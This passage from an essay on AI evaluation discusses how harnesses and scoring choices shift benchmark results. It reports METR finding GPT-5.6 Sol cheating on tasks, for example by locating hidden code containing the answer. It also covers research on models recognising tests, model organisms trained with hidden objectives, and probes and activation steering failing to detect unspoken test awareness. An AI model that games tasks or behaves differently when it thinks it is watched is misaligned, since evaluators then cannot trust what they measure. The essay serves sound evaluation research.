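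For testing, it matters more when a system changes than which kind it belongs to. Looping happens between versions, when developers train a new model or modify an old one. If they leave a model unchanged, an evaluator can ask it the same question a thousand times, and it will have no memory of the earlier attempts. A psychologist cannot do this with a person, so in this respect an unchanged model is a more stable test subject. But even an unchanged model may respond to signs of a test within a single conversation, and repeating the test will not reveal this if every repetition contains the same signs.

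### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Some disagreements between test results have nothing to do with a model's recognizing the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. To play, a model needs a "harness", the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can keep from one turn to the next. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

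| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35.9 points at every setting. The harness also affects how much additional reasoning seems to help. Going from low to maximum reasoning adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the other.

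Astra does far better when it keeps its earlier reasoning, and neither the measurements nor the effect is in much doubt. The description is less certain, because "Astra's score" doesn't specify whether the preserved reasoning is part of the model or part of the apparatus. ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer different questions. The Standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

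Many news reports missed this distinction. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9 percent. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7 percent, still a large improvement. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, described the effect of similar settings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

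The benchmark and the AI systems it tests also influence each other. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even when they solved a game, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum reasoning used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The foundation designs each benchmark to follow advances in AI and is now considering what the next one should measure. A score on one version therefore lacks the lasting meaning of a measured wavelength, even if the old games and records remain available.

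### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model found hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three results:

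| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

A simplified calculation shows why a decision about scoring can matter so much. Suppose that the probability of success on a task of length t is

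p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. Solving for h gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, an AI system might succeed honestly 6 times, cheat 6 times and fail 8 times. If β is 1, its horizon would be about 7 hours if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 12 if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 24 if the evaluator counts them as successes. If β is 0.5, the horizons would be about 3, 9 and 36 hours. The horizon depends more on how the evaluator scores a few attempts when the curve is flatter.

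METR has records of what the model did, so the readings are fairly secure, although it may have missed some cheating. The effect is also real in this setup, but it might differ in another, because METR thinks the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The measured value is in doubt, and more attempts of the same kind would not settle it, because somebody has to decide whether finding the hidden answer counts as doing the task. Discarding the doubtful attempts is also a choice that affects the result. It left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and if a model cheats mostly when it would otherwise fail, it makes the model look better than it is.

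METR considers none of the three values robust. Based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This judgment is probably reasonable, but it relies partly on an expectation about the answer, which is what misled Einstein and de Haas. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR states that it did not change its conclusions in response.

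METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such behavior. It would worry more if a future model showed much less cheating, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. In Mayo's terms, finding no misbehavior is good evidence that a model behaves well only if the evaluator would probably have noticed misbehavior. This is hard to establish when the model can recognize a test.

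### What a model writes about being tested

"Evaluation awareness" means a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and the term does not imply conscious experience. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported with OpenAI that this awareness increased during one experimental training run. The rate at which the model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The training aimed to make the model more capable, not to teach it about tests.

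The rate at which a model mentions a test is the product of two unknown quantities:

mentions = (share of tests it recognizes) × (share of recognized tests it mentions).

If the model recognized half of the tests throughout, it went from mentioning 4 percent of the ones it recognized to mentioning about 41 percent. If it always mentioned half of the tests it recognized, it went from recognizing 4 percent of all the tests to recognizing about 41 percent. Both cases produce the same count, so the count is fairly safe, but the description "awareness rose" is open to question. One training run also can't show whether the effect is regular enough to be a phenomenon in Hacking's sense.

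Two measures of whether a model recognizes a test can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. But the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. If their answers are correct, the share of recognized tests that the model mentioned fell from about 88 to 5 percent. But the question itself may prompt the model to think of a test, so the answers don't show what it had recognized during the task.

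*EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats how often models say they are being tested as a lower bound on how often they recognize a test. It reports that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time but do not clearly behave as if they were unaware of them. Recognizing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models (ones whose internal numbers anyone can download) that found at most small effects on the models' answers. But researchers from Apollo and OpenAI found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

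### Planting flaws to calibrate auditors

If nobody knows what a model has recognized or is trying to do, evaluators can practice on a model with a known flaw. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Like LIGO's blind injections, this exercise tested the investigators' judgment as well as their instruments.

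In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues applied the idea to unspoken evaluation awareness. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol was meant to show, for each answer, whether the model had recognized a test. The table shows how often the symbol appeared on some of the tests and in ordinary conversations, with and without an explicit statement that the interaction was an evaluation.

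| Material | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Scenarios with a chance to misbehave (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared. They used three families of methods:

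- Linear probes look for a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates two kinds of prompt.
- The Jacobian Lens translates those numbers into words the model is inclined to produce.
- Activation Oracles are copies of the model that have learned to answer questions about its internal activity.

None of them did consistently better than chance. This failure is significant because Donnelly and colleagues consider their model an easy case that relies on conspicuous signs of a test.

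But the failure could be partly due to the symbol. On the scenarios with a chance to misbehave, the model almost never produced the symbol, even when told that it was in an evaluation. Either it did not believe the statement or it believed it without producing the symbol. In the second case, a method that correctly detected awareness would have been scored as wrong. This is a small version of the experimenters' regress, since the researchers need good labels to judge the methods but cannot independently check every label. They do have some evidence that the labels are good, because telling the model it was in an evaluation made the symbol far more common on most of the tests.

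Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, takes more care over calibration. He wanted to measure how retraining changes a model's tendencies. He compares his approach to checking a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading twice for one object and the right reading for a known weight. He first compared two samples of answers from the same model and found no difference, as expected. He then retrained two small models on medical advice that included a known share of subtly harmful advice, and measured how much each share changed their answers. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

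Collins's objection to surrogate signals applies to all of this work, and more strongly than in physics, because a planted flaw may differ from a natural one in an obvious way. Researchers plant a flaw by training on examples they have chosen, whereas a natural one may have survived repeated attempts to find and remove it, and so may be harder to detect. Auditors who find a planted flaw show that they can find some flaws, but their success rate may not be the same for the flaws that matter most. A failure to find a planted flaw is more informative, as long as the flaw was no harder to find than a natural one.

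### Intervening on a model's internal states

Hacking trusted the microscope partly because a biologist can push a needle into a cell and watch what changes. Researchers can similarly alter a model's internal numbers, or "activations", while it runs. They have an advantage over the biologist because they can repeat the same prompt with and without the change and keep everything else the same.

To find a direction associated with being tested, Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If aᵢ(user) and aᵢ(evaluator) are the activations for the i-th pair, the direction is the average difference,

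v = (1/16) × Σ (aᵢ(user) − aᵢ(evaluator)).

They then pushed the activations along this line while the model answered other questions. A separate AI model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly the answers showed awareness of a test. Pushing toward the evaluator side raised the average score by up to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Pushing too hard made one model return empty answers, much as a biologist sometimes bursts the cell.

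This shows that the direction can make a model talk about being tested, but not that a model has recognized a test whenever its activations lie on that side. In the same study, a prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and mostly no better than for a random direction. Adding the word "evaluation" to a prompt could also make a model talk about tests, without showing whether it would have recognized a test without that word.

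Like the fixatives that produced mesosomes, the intervention may create something that never occurs in normal use. Researchers can reduce this worry by using small changes and comparing them with random ones of the same size. They can also test the intervention on a planted behavior. Tim Tian Hua and colleagues trained a model to write its code differently during evaluations, then altered its activations so that during a test it behaved as it did with real users. Because they knew the intended behavior in both settings, they could see that the intervention had the right effect. An evaluator of an ordinary model can't make the same check, because she is still trying to find out how the model behaves with real users.

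A model that has been stopped from mentioning a test may still recognize it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) intervenes on individual neurons to study how mentioning a test relates to refusing a request, without assuming that suppressing the mention removes unspoken awareness. An evaluator who made that assumption might take the model's silence as evidence that the intervention had worked.

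### Whether internal methods are independent

Agreement between methods would be more convincing, just as it was when two unrelated microscopes showed the same dots in a platelet. But methods with different names can share a source of error. Heidari and colleagues took their 16 pairs of prompts from Hua's study, and Donnelly and colleagues included two probes from that study among their ten. If these probes agreed, the shared wording of their prompts might be the reason. Donnelly and colleagues' other methods work differently, but the team built them all on the same base model.

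The choice of test material can also be a shared fault. Heidari and colleagues report that, in each of six models, their probe separated benchmark questions from real users' conversations with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation, so 0.5 is chance. But benchmark questions also differ from conversations in subject and style, and a probe may respond to those differences. Choosing the best of many layers can also raise the score by chance, as Levine's choice of thresholds did. A comparison with random directions makes chance a less likely explanation, but it can't show whether the probe responds to testing or to style. To find out, researchers would need tests and real requests that differ only in whether they are tests.

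Kaplan's experiment shows how researchers can learn from a disagreement between methods. He compared the models' answers with readings of their internal activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, both changed steadily as the share of harmful training increased. In Qwen3.5-9B, which does reason, the readings changed but the answers stayed the same until the training was 90 percent harmful. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that training below that level had not affected the model.

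When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers also shifted steadily, closely matching the internal readings. He looked for signs that Qwen had been reasoning its way to a good answer while hiding bad intentions, and found none. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, so recognition of the test probably does not explain the result, though he could not rule it out.

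Kaplan could interpret the disagreement because he knew how much harmful advice he had used and could change one setting at a time. Evaluators of a commercial model usually don't know what flaw to expect, and often can't see its activations. They can still change the reasoning setting where the developer allows it. If the answers shift, they can't rely on a test with reasoning switched on to judge how the model behaves without it.
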